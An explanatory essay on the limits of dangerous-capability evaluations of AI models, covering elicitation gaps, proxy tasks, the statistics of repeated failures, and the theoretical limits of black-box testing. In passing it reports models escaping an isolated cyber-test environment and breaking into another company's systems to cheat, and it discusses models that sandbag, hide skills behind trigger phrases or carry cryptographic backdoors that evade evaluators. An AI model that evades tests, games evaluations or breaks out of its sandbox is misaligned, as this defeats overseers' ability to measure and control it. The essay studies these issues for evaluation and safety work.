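# How assumptions about a model's design limit tests for dangerous AI capabilities

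## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what does a negative result claim?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has an ability that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. AI developers, government institutes and private organizations run these tests on new models, mostly before release. The results inform decisions about who may use a model and with what safeguards. When a model fails the test, the evaluators report a negative result, meaning that the ability appears to be absent or too weak to matter. If the model does have the ability, the result is a false negative.

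Many impressive skills are harmless, so evaluators need a rule for choosing which capabilities to test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment is little help to a person without centrifuges or uranium, but it may be a lot of help to a state that has both.

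Dangerous-capability evaluations measure a model's capability, meaning what it could do if it tried. Its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when left to itself, matters to these evaluations only when it distorts the score, for example when the model refuses the task. A model that is very capable of hacking may have no propensity to hack anyone, but a malicious user could still use it to do so.

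### How a language model is made and run

Most of the models tested are large language models, which are mathematical functions whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The function takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

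Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they feed the model an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the pretraining data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text from other models. Then, in post-training, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers from an assistant. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

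Training doesn't produce a list of what the model can do. An ability such as finding software flaws develops through prediction and practice, without an engineer writing it in, and people discover it by trying the model out. Post-training also teaches models to refuse certain requests. A refusal is scored the same way as an inability, so evaluators often ask for a version without safeguards. Anthropic has such a "helpful-only" version. It also takes snapshots of a model at various points in training, so a test result always applies to one particular version.

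How people run the finished model matters too. Most current models reason in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For longer tasks, evaluators put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's output to tools such as a command line and returns the results to the model, for as many turns as the task needs. Longer reasoning and more turns use more inference compute, the computation used to work on a task, which evaluators often measure in tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sets models "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. It allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per run on the easier challenges and up to 50 million on the harder ones. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026,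 succeeded on them 73% of the time.

Evaluators also differ in how much access they have to the model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can inspect or change the model's weights and internal activity. Outside evaluators usually have close to black-box access. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026), for example, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 with ten business days of access through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a model, and could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR based its assessment mainly on that information, along with background on earlier models, and used its own tests as a complement.

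### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and by which steps. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a top level called Critical. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), a model reaches that level for cyberattacks when it can turn a user's high-level objectives into novel, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets.

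Nobody can responsibly test this on a real company, so evaluators need a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. AISI uses cyber ranges, which it describes as expert-built, simulated networks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for the model to find.

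The next step is elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its best performance. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards so that a refusal would not be mistaken for an inability. It also let the runs go on for a long time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and $168 of model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures.

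AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, 12 out of 12 for the newer model and 11 out of 11 for the older one. An infrastructure fault cut off the older model's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model used for comparison, failed every time. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

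Finally, someone has to compare the score with a threshold and act on the result. AISI judged that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at the Critical level. OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra that rating in September, the first time any model had received it. The rating followed expert-led tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026), a Korean account of the announcement, explains that a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as the ones required before release. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High, one level lower. OpenAI's lighter treatment of Sol therefore rested on a negative finding, that Sol had not reached Critical. Sol's later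 failures on Zero Energy are consistent with that finding but don't prove it.

### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

A model can do a task if at least one way of running it works, so a single genuine success is enough to show the capability. A claim that the model cannot do the task means that no prompt, scaffold, computing budget or further training would enable it to, and any test tries only a few of these. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

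GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Other researchers then put the same model, with unchanged weights, into a better scaffold called Project Naptime. It exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test finds and the capability that better elicitation would reveal. Here it was as much as 95 percentage points.

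A little probability shows how much a failure is worth. Suppose that a model without the ability never passes the test, and let β be the test's false-negative rate, the chance that a model with the ability fails it. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds that the model has the ability, after a failure = β × the odds before

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a model is 50% likely to have an ability, and β is the chance that the test misses the ability if the model has it. If β is 5%, a failed test lowers the evaluator's probability to about 5%. If β is 95%, it lowers it only to 49%. In the buffer overflow tests of GPT-4 Turbo, the first scaffold missed the model's ability about 95% of the time, so a failure was almost no evidence that the model lacked it. Evaluators seldom know β, because to measure it they would need models that they already knew to have the ability.

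Repeating a test reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. AISI averages five runs per challenge for recent models. If a model fails a challenge in all five independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Fifty failures in a row would lower that limit to about 6%. Both figures apply only to the set-up tested, so even fifty failures with a poor scaffold don't show how the model would perform with a good one.

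Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failure is not strong evidence on its own. This seems right for a quick test but too sweeping for a thorough one, because a determined attempt at elicitation can lower β. They allow for something similar in the case of human misuse, where evaluators only have to draw out the model's abilities better than any attacker would. This is possible in principle, though Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations at the time achieved it. The argument doesn't apply to a model that acts on its own, since such a model might use abilities that no human tester had brought out. They also suggest, very tentatively, that elicitation may get easier as developers train models directly for long tasks with tools.

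Successes need checking as well, because a model can reach the right answer in a way the test didn't intend. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped from their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The score from such a run is worthless, though the break-in itself was better proof of hacking ability than the test could have provided. Even a valid success proves the ability only under the test's conditions. Zero Energy was smaller than a typical company network, had no internet connection and had no security team on duty, so the Astra results don't show how the models would perform against active defenders.

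### Who relies on negative results

Developers rely most directly on negative results. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that name certain capabilities in advance and tie safeguards to them. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the usual ways to show that a model falls short of such a threshold, all of which end in a negative result. A developer can show that the model scores lower across the board than an earlier one it has already judged safe, or that the model lacks a skill experts regard as a bottleneck, such as the ability to guide a novice through laboratory work. It can also have people act out much of an attack, with and without the model, and find that the model makes no real difference.

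Outside evaluators tend to claim less. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and reported that it was "not able to upper-bound" the model's capabilities because it had too few hard tasks. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November it published a similar judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2. It was uncertain, but thought full automation of AI research unlikely. In its September summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR warns that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, examined a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the biological safeguards removed. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up.

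A model can score zero on one evaluator's test and clearly succeed on another's. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, covers a set of challenges on real software and hardware in four grades of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges and none of the Elite ones, the top grade. OpenAI rated the same model Critical, and it solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

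Anthropic's decisions on biological and chemical weapons in late 2026 show how much can depend on a negative result. A model reaches the company's lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion. It did so partly because the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2, so the second negative result is subject to some of the same uncertainty as the first.

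In November, Anthropic again concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the main evidence. Teams worked with the model on proxy tasks, one of which involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The corresponding estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic then released the model to everyone as Fable, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and to organizations that apply for access as Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

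Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict on CB-2 but objects that Anthropic never made clear what score would have reversed it, and he doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The system card also reports that the teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed at least partly to the software around the model and its use of tools. That software may therefore account for some of the lost feasibility points, and improving it could recover them without any change to the model.

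## What must be assumed before failure counts as inability?

The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 only if they reflect the model and not the software around it. Every negative result depends on assumptions like this, and if one is false, the model may still have the ability.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions that evaluators make when they test an existing model: that they have considered every way it could cause harm, that their proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous tasks, and that they have drawn out the model's full abilities. Predictions about future models need further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does.

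### Threats, proxies and elicitation

Evaluators can only test for dangers they have thought of, so a model could fail every test and still be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify assuming that their list of threats is complete when the concern is misuse by people. The list needs to cover only the routes that malicious people could find, and evaluators can ask experts for help. The assumption is harder to justify when the attacker is a state with its own specialists, because such states' capabilities are classified and evaluators don't know what they have to match.

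The assumption is much harder to justify for an AI system acting on its own, because it might find routes that no human would. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, models in an OpenAI cyber evaluation did more than OpenAI had built the test to measure.

Failing a proxy task rules out a dangerous ability only if every model with that ability can also do the proxy. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can break into a company, and their proxy is to find an unknown flaw in the company's software. A model that fails might still get in by persuading an employee to hand over a password, so its failure is weak evidence that it can't break in. To rule out an ability, evaluators need a proxy that is no harder than the real task and that is required by every way of doing it.

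Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption that a harmful task requires the proxy skill may be justifiable for misuse, provided that evaluators understand the threats as well as attackers do. They don't see how to justify it for autonomous systems, because a model might do the harmful task in a way that humans wouldn't and that doesn't require that skill.

Elicitation is also easier to defend when the concern is misuse, because a developer can give evaluators advantages that attackers lack. Evaluators might get a version without safety training and permission to fine-tune it, while the public gets only monitored access. Evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, because attackers can then fine-tune the model too. A claim about misuse can therefore depend on the developer's computer security, which a test of the model's capabilities doesn't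 measure.

Evaluators testing an autonomous system have to get close to the model's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart say it is currently unclear how evaluators could justify claiming that they had. They may overstate the difficulty a little. A model acting alone has to work out how to use its own abilities with the tools and computing budget it has, so evaluators don't need to rule out every method that a large human team could devise. They would still need to know that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

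Tests have improved since 2024, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that evaluators still can't rely on them to show that a model lacks a particular harmful ability.

### Four kinds of assumption about the model

Barnett and Thiergart list what evaluators have to get right. Whether evaluators succeed depends partly on the model's architecture, its training, how people run it, and whether it performs as well as it can.

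**Architecture.** Many tests reset the model before every run. This suits a model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier sessions. If a system kept learning across sessions, the same test would measure only what it could do before that learning. Barnett and Thiergart suggest no longer treating a system that can teach itself new abilities as having a fixed set of capabilities. Mathematical results about testing also depend on architecture. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) develops a theory of what an evaluator can certify, but the theory excludes models that carry memory from one test question to the next.

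A model's training data affects which dangers evaluators should look for. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might spot biological threats that humans miss. Evaluators who believed it had seen only ordinary text would have little reason to test for that ability. A developer could also train a model to show a skill only when a certain phrase appears in its input, and ordinary test questions would then be very unlikely to reveal the skill.

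Users may run a model with different prompts, tools and computing budgets from those used in a test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about one testing configuration. Models can also learn from material that users put in the prompt. A model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might look safe, yet a few worked examples could raise its performance to the required level. Barnett and Thiergart consider this improvement hard to predict from the component scores.

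*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On this definition, a failure shows inability only if the model was trying. It may instead have refused, given up early or deliberately done badly. Mahran concludes that anyone who infers inability from behavior alone has to assume the model is cooperating, since an evaluator can't distinguish a weak model from a stronger one that exactly imitates its behavior.

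These kinds of doubt overlap. If a model shows a skill only after a trigger phrase, that habit came from training, but during the test its failure looks like lack of effort. The distinction is still useful because each kind calls for different evidence. Better scaffolds and longer runs reduce doubt about how people will run the model, but they do less to settle how the developer built and trained it. Evaluators may have to learn that from records or by inspecting the model itself.

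### Why more tests cannot remove a shared blind spot

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Their test would reveal the capability 90% of the time if the model had it, and a model without it always fails. Among 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability, and the test would miss 20 of them. The other 800 would also fail, so 20 of the 820 failing models, or 2.4%, would have the capability. If the test revealed the capability only half the time, it would miss 100 of the 200, and a failing model would have an 11% chance of having the capability.

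Now suppose there is also a 5% chance, independent of whether the model has the capability, that its design prevents every test from detecting that capability. For example, all the tests might rely on a tool that doesn't work properly with this design. Of the 200 capable models, 10 have such a design. Those 10 fail however many tests the evaluators run, and so do the 800 models without the capability. Even after unlimited testing, 10 of the 810 models that have failed every test have the capability, or about 1.2%.

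The table shows the chance that the model has the capability after it fails a series of tests. Each test detects 90% of capable models, excluding those it can never detect, and misses among the remaining models are independent across tests.

| Failed tests in a row | No shared blind spot | 5% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.025% | 1.3% |
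| Unlimited | 0% | 1.2% |

If we allow for the blind spot, more testing after the third failure is almost useless. Evidence about the design would help much more. If an inspection lowered the chance of a design that causes the blind spot from 5% to 1%, the remaining 1.2% chance that the model has the capability would fall to about 0.25%.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for this situation. They were writing about catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and physics experiments gone wrong, but the formula applies here too. Let X mean that the model has the capability, and let A mean that the assumptions behind the tests are true:

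P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

After endless failures, P(X | A) is zero, because working tests would have found the capability by now. If the assumptions are false, the tests provide no evidence either way, so P(X | not A) is still 20%. P(not A) has risen from 5% to about 6.2%, because a run of failures is more likely when the model's design prevents the tests from detecting the capability. Multiplying 20% by 6.2% gives the same 1.2% for P(X).

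Ord and colleagues use the formula to show that a very low risk estimate can be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They add that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt but can never remove it. Tests that share an assumption about the model's design don't count as independent arguments.

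The example may be too optimistic in treating the blind spot as independent of the capability. Hiding an ability probably takes some ability, so it may be more common among capable models. If 30% of capable models could evade every test, then however many tests a model failed, there would still be about a 7% chance that it had the capability. All these inputs are illustrative, and real evaluators have little basis for choosing them. A 1% or 7% chance could be tolerable for a model that might help with petty fraud and far too high for one that might help start a pandemic.

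### What company reports leave unstated

Readers can judge a negative result only if the developer explains the assumptions behind it, and developers often haven't. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have put them over its High threshold. On three of four biology tests, its o3 model matched or beat the expert baseline. OpenAI didn't explain why these scores still fell short, or what score would have changed its conclusion.

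Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area because it didn't consistently get users through the key bottlenecks. The published scores came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. To accept the conclusion, a reader had to assume that these tests were valid proxies for laboratory work and that the scores were low enough to show inability.

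Developers also said little about elicitation. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the same model on the same part. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable but didn't explain the difference. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts.

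These models are now old, and a few examples can't show how common the problem is, but broader reviews have found similar gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that developers may describe a model as "above human average" without clearly defining which humans they mean. *AI安全指数*, a Chinese repost of an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, quotes a reviewer who found that the reasoning linking a test to the risk was "usually absent".

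The policies behind the reports are vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover written commitments, so a company's actual testing could be better or worse.

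Evaluators may not notice their own assumptions. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already has a theory of what capability means, though they usually leave it unstated. They show that reported performance can change a lot with the evaluator's modeling assumptions, and they propose an "Evaluation Card" for recording them.

Outside evaluators often can't fill in information that a developer omits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. They may have to rely on the developer's account of the model's architecture and training.

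Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required regular Risk Reports that connect a model's capabilities to specific threats and safeguards, and explain why the company decided to go ahead. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company did this in a structured way, but that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

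### Declare, justify or stop

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require this kind of explanation. A developer that relies on evaluations to show safety would have to list its assumptions and justify each one. Outside experts would review the list, and the developer would publish it unless doing so was dangerous, for instance because it would alert attackers to a new threat. Development would stop if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger, if the developer provided no list, or if the reviewers found the justifications inadequate. For high-risk systems, the reviewers would have to consider the assumptions very likely to hold.

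Read literally, the rule would stop a lot of work. Barnett and Thiergart themselves think nobody can currently justify the assumptions about autonomous systems, so a developer of a high-risk system would fail the review no matter how carefully it had tested.

Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, that uncertainty would be enough to halt development, even without a clear sign of danger.

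Critics of strict stopping rules also worry about competitors. Anthropic once promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones. Williams and Freund agree that this problem is real. The objection is stronger against one company's promise than against Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, since a law would bind every developer in its jurisdiction, though developers in other countries could still carry on.

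A severe penalty can also distort the evidence. Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a capability threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. A rule that stops development when a justification fails would encourage developers to write overconfident justifications. Expert review would help only if the reviewers had enough access to catch the overconfident claims.

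Weaker rules also have drawbacks. Williams and Freund think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though they came to view the new policy more favorably overall. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. Its reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

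Developers could declare their assumptions without accepting an automatic stop. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) proposes a 13-part declaration that evaluators complete before they look at the final test data. They write down exactly what they observed, what they want to conclude from it and what could defeat the conclusion. One example replaces the vague claim that a model's legal ability carries over to practice with a prediction that fewer than 3% of its memos on a defined type of request will have a serious defect after review. A comparable claim about hacking would specify the attacker, the target, the tools and the computing budget.

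A developer that can't justify its assumptions could also treat the capability as present and add safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that a safety case can rest on controls that prevent harm even if the model is capable. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections against biological and chemical misuse without being sure its models needed them. This approach avoids a halt and is consistent with Barnett and Thiergart's main point, that nobody should infer safety from an unsupported negative result.

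Relying on safeguards works best for misuse, because filters and access limits act on human users. With an autonomous system, the safeguards have to hold against the model itself, and how strong they need to be depends on the abilities that the evaluators couldn't measure, so the argument for stopping is much stronger.

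## What can be proved by testing a model from the outside?

Most outside evaluators have little more than black-box access to a model, and there are mathematical limits to what they can learn that way. Some of these limits depend only on sample size and apply to any model. Others depend on how a developer might have built the model, or on whether the model could imitate a weaker one.

### What a run of failures can show

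Suppose a model attempts n independent tasks of the same kind and fails every one. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large n, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 failures in a row, the limit is about 1%.

Doctors use the same rule for complications they haven't yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it when surgeons were claiming zero deaths in their series of operations. They give it for n above 30. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call it very accurate for large n. The rule works badly for short runs. After five trials without a complication, it gives 60%, while the exact limit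 is 45%.

The limit applies only to the set-up that the evaluators tested, however many trials they run. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 rewordings of one question are closer to one independent trial than to 300.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies these statistics to tests that try to provoke harmful outputs. If a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, testing 299 prompts gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response. Rarer behavior is much harder to exclude. Suppose evaluators think a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. If they then see no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%.

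Evaluators can learn more from a better test than from a longer one. In Kaur's example, a procedure succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones (both figures are illustrative). If the procedure fails once against a model, the odds that the model is risky fall by a factor of nine. Evaluators would need about 4,400 harmless responses to learn as much from a fixed set of prompts that a risky model answers harmfully 0.1% of the time and an acceptable model 0.05% of the time.

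Even a tiny failure rate matters when a model is used very heavily. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers a failure so rare that a million test prompts would probably miss it, while ten billion prompts in real use would produce it about a hundred times. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of real use also can't reliably measure events that are rare enough. Researchers can estimate the rates of rarer failures by scoring how close each response came to a failure and extrapolating from the highest scores. But the estimate will tend to be too low if people give the model a rare kind of input that the tests lacked.

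Dangerous tasks often have many steps, and complete successes may be too rare to test for directly. Evaluators can instead divide the task into milestones and start the model at each one from a prepared state. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what evaluators can conclude from the results depends on how much progress the model loses when it fails. In the paper's example, the model fails ten times at each of four milestones, and the evaluators want 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the whole task is at most 1%. The results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones if every failure sends the model back to the start, but for only 10 if the model keeps its progress.

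Forty failures are still compatible with a success rate of almost 9% at each milestone. At that rate, a model that has to pass all four milestones in a row succeeds about once in 17,000 tries. A model that saves its progress can pass them on separate tries, so it needs only four successes in total. Evaluators who have only the test results can't tell which case applies, because they don't know whether the scaffold saves the model's work.

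Even the smaller figure depends on the untested assumption that the model never has a better chance at a milestone in use than it had in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the figure can be too low even if this holds on average. Suppose a model picks a good strategy at the start of 9% of its attempts at a two-step task, and a good strategy makes both steps succeed. Tested separately, each step succeeds 9% of the time. Multiplying the two rates suggests a 0.8% chance of completing the task, but the real chance is 9%.

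### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how wrong evaluators can be when a model is used under different conditions from those it was tested in. He compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except when its input contains a trigger. The trigger could be a secret phrase or something ordinary. In one of his examples, a self-driving car is tested with very little snow and then bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time.

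The result uses four quantities:

- ε is the chance that a random test input contains the trigger.
- δ is the chance that an input in real use contains it.
- L is the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of random tests.

The evaluators use the test results to estimate the model's average harm in use. Srivastava proves that, whatever method they choose, their average error for at least one of the two models must be at least:

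(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

A single test misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so all m tests miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. If they all miss, the safe and unsafe models produce the same results, and the evaluators have no basis for giving them different estimates. But the models' true levels of harm differ by δL, so no single estimate can be close to both. The factor of one quarter comes from the details of the proof.

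Suppose the trigger appears in 1 of every 10,000 test inputs and in half of all inputs during actual use, so ε = 1/10,000 and δ = 0.5. Let L = 1, meaning the unsafe model always does harm when the trigger is present and never otherwise. After 1,000 random tests, the evaluators have a 90% chance of not having encountered the trigger. The error bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11.

| Random tests | Chance that none contains the trigger | Lower bound on the error |
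|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.046 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.006 |

Evaluators would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding the trigger. The bound also somewhat understates their error. Evaluators who have seen no trigger and guess 0.25, halfway between the two possible levels of harm, are off by 0.25 whichever model they have.

The 3/n rule still holds in this example, but it limits the harm rate only under test conditions. After 1,000 harmless responses, it gives an upper bound of 0.3%. The unsafe model's rate in testing is 0.01%, which is below that bound, but the same model does harm half the time in use.

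Drawing the tests from real use would solve this problem, because five inputs would then include the trigger 97% of the time. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves that random samples can certify average performance on known kinds of use, without any assumption about the model. If the model will serve several groups of users, evaluators can reuse samples across groups whose inputs overlap, but they may have to test the other groups separately.

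Evaluators seldom have such samples before release, when nobody has used the model yet. Average performance is also the wrong measure for some dangers, because a person trying to build a weapon will send unusual inputs and keep trying new ones until something works.

### Evaluators who choose their questions

Skilled evaluators don't pick inputs at random. A tester who suspects that snow will confuse a car can go and find some snow. For evaluators who choose each question in light of the previous answers, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound:

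(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

With the same numbers as before, this comes to about 0.00002, roughly 5,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. The proof spreads the trigger so evenly over the possible inputs that every question has the same small chance of containing it, however cleverly the evaluators choose. But this also makes the trigger rare in real use, on average, so the unsafe model does very little harm and evaluators who call it safe make only a small error.

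To make the trigger both common in use and hidden from a clever questioner, Srivastava needs the cryptographic assumption that trapdoor one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. If they exist, there are unsafe models whose trigger is present in every real use, yet evaluators with limited computing power can distinguish them from safe models at most negligibly better than chance. This result requires that the evaluators have neither the key nor any way to compute the function themselves.

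If the cryptographic assumption is true, this theorem rules out a universal guarantee from black-box tests. It is much less informative about ordinary models, because the hidden trigger works only if someone with the key supplies the right inputs, which would take deliberate sabotage. Srivastava notes that his bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. If a model has an ordinary blind spot, such as snow, choosing better questions can help a lot.

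Wu and colleagues show that letting evaluators choose the questions has limits even without cryptography. Suppose a model takes 40-bit inputs, of which there are about 1.1 trillion, and has a dangerous skill on only 2,001 consecutive inputs. If that block is equally likely to be anywhere, evaluators who ask 137 million questions have at most about a 25% chance of hitting it, however they choose the questions. A small program could behave like this, since it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers.

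Wu and colleagues also give a case in which a few tests are enough because evaluators already know a great deal about the model. The evaluators know that it computes some parity function, which reports whether the number of ones in a fixed selection of the input's bits is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random inputs will expose a wrong function 99.9% of the time.

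### Models that can tell more apart than their evaluators

In all these results, an evaluator could still ask a revealing question by luck. But no such question exists if a model answers every question exactly as a weaker model would. Mahran studies this problem by describing each agent, whether evaluator or model, by which inputs it can tell apart. Inputs that an agent can't distinguish go into the same group, and the set of all its groups is the agent's partition.

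For example, an evaluator might be given four worked solutions to a math problem. Two end with the answer 3 and two with 8. In each pair, one solution's reasoning is valid and the other's is flawed. The evaluator checks only the final answer, so it partitions the solutions into two groups, the 3s and the 8s.

Mahran's "echo test" measures whether a model can tell apart the solutions that the evaluator can tell apart. The evaluator sends the model a solution and accepts any reply that the evaluator can't distinguish from it, which here means any solution with the same final answer. The table shows how four models might perform.

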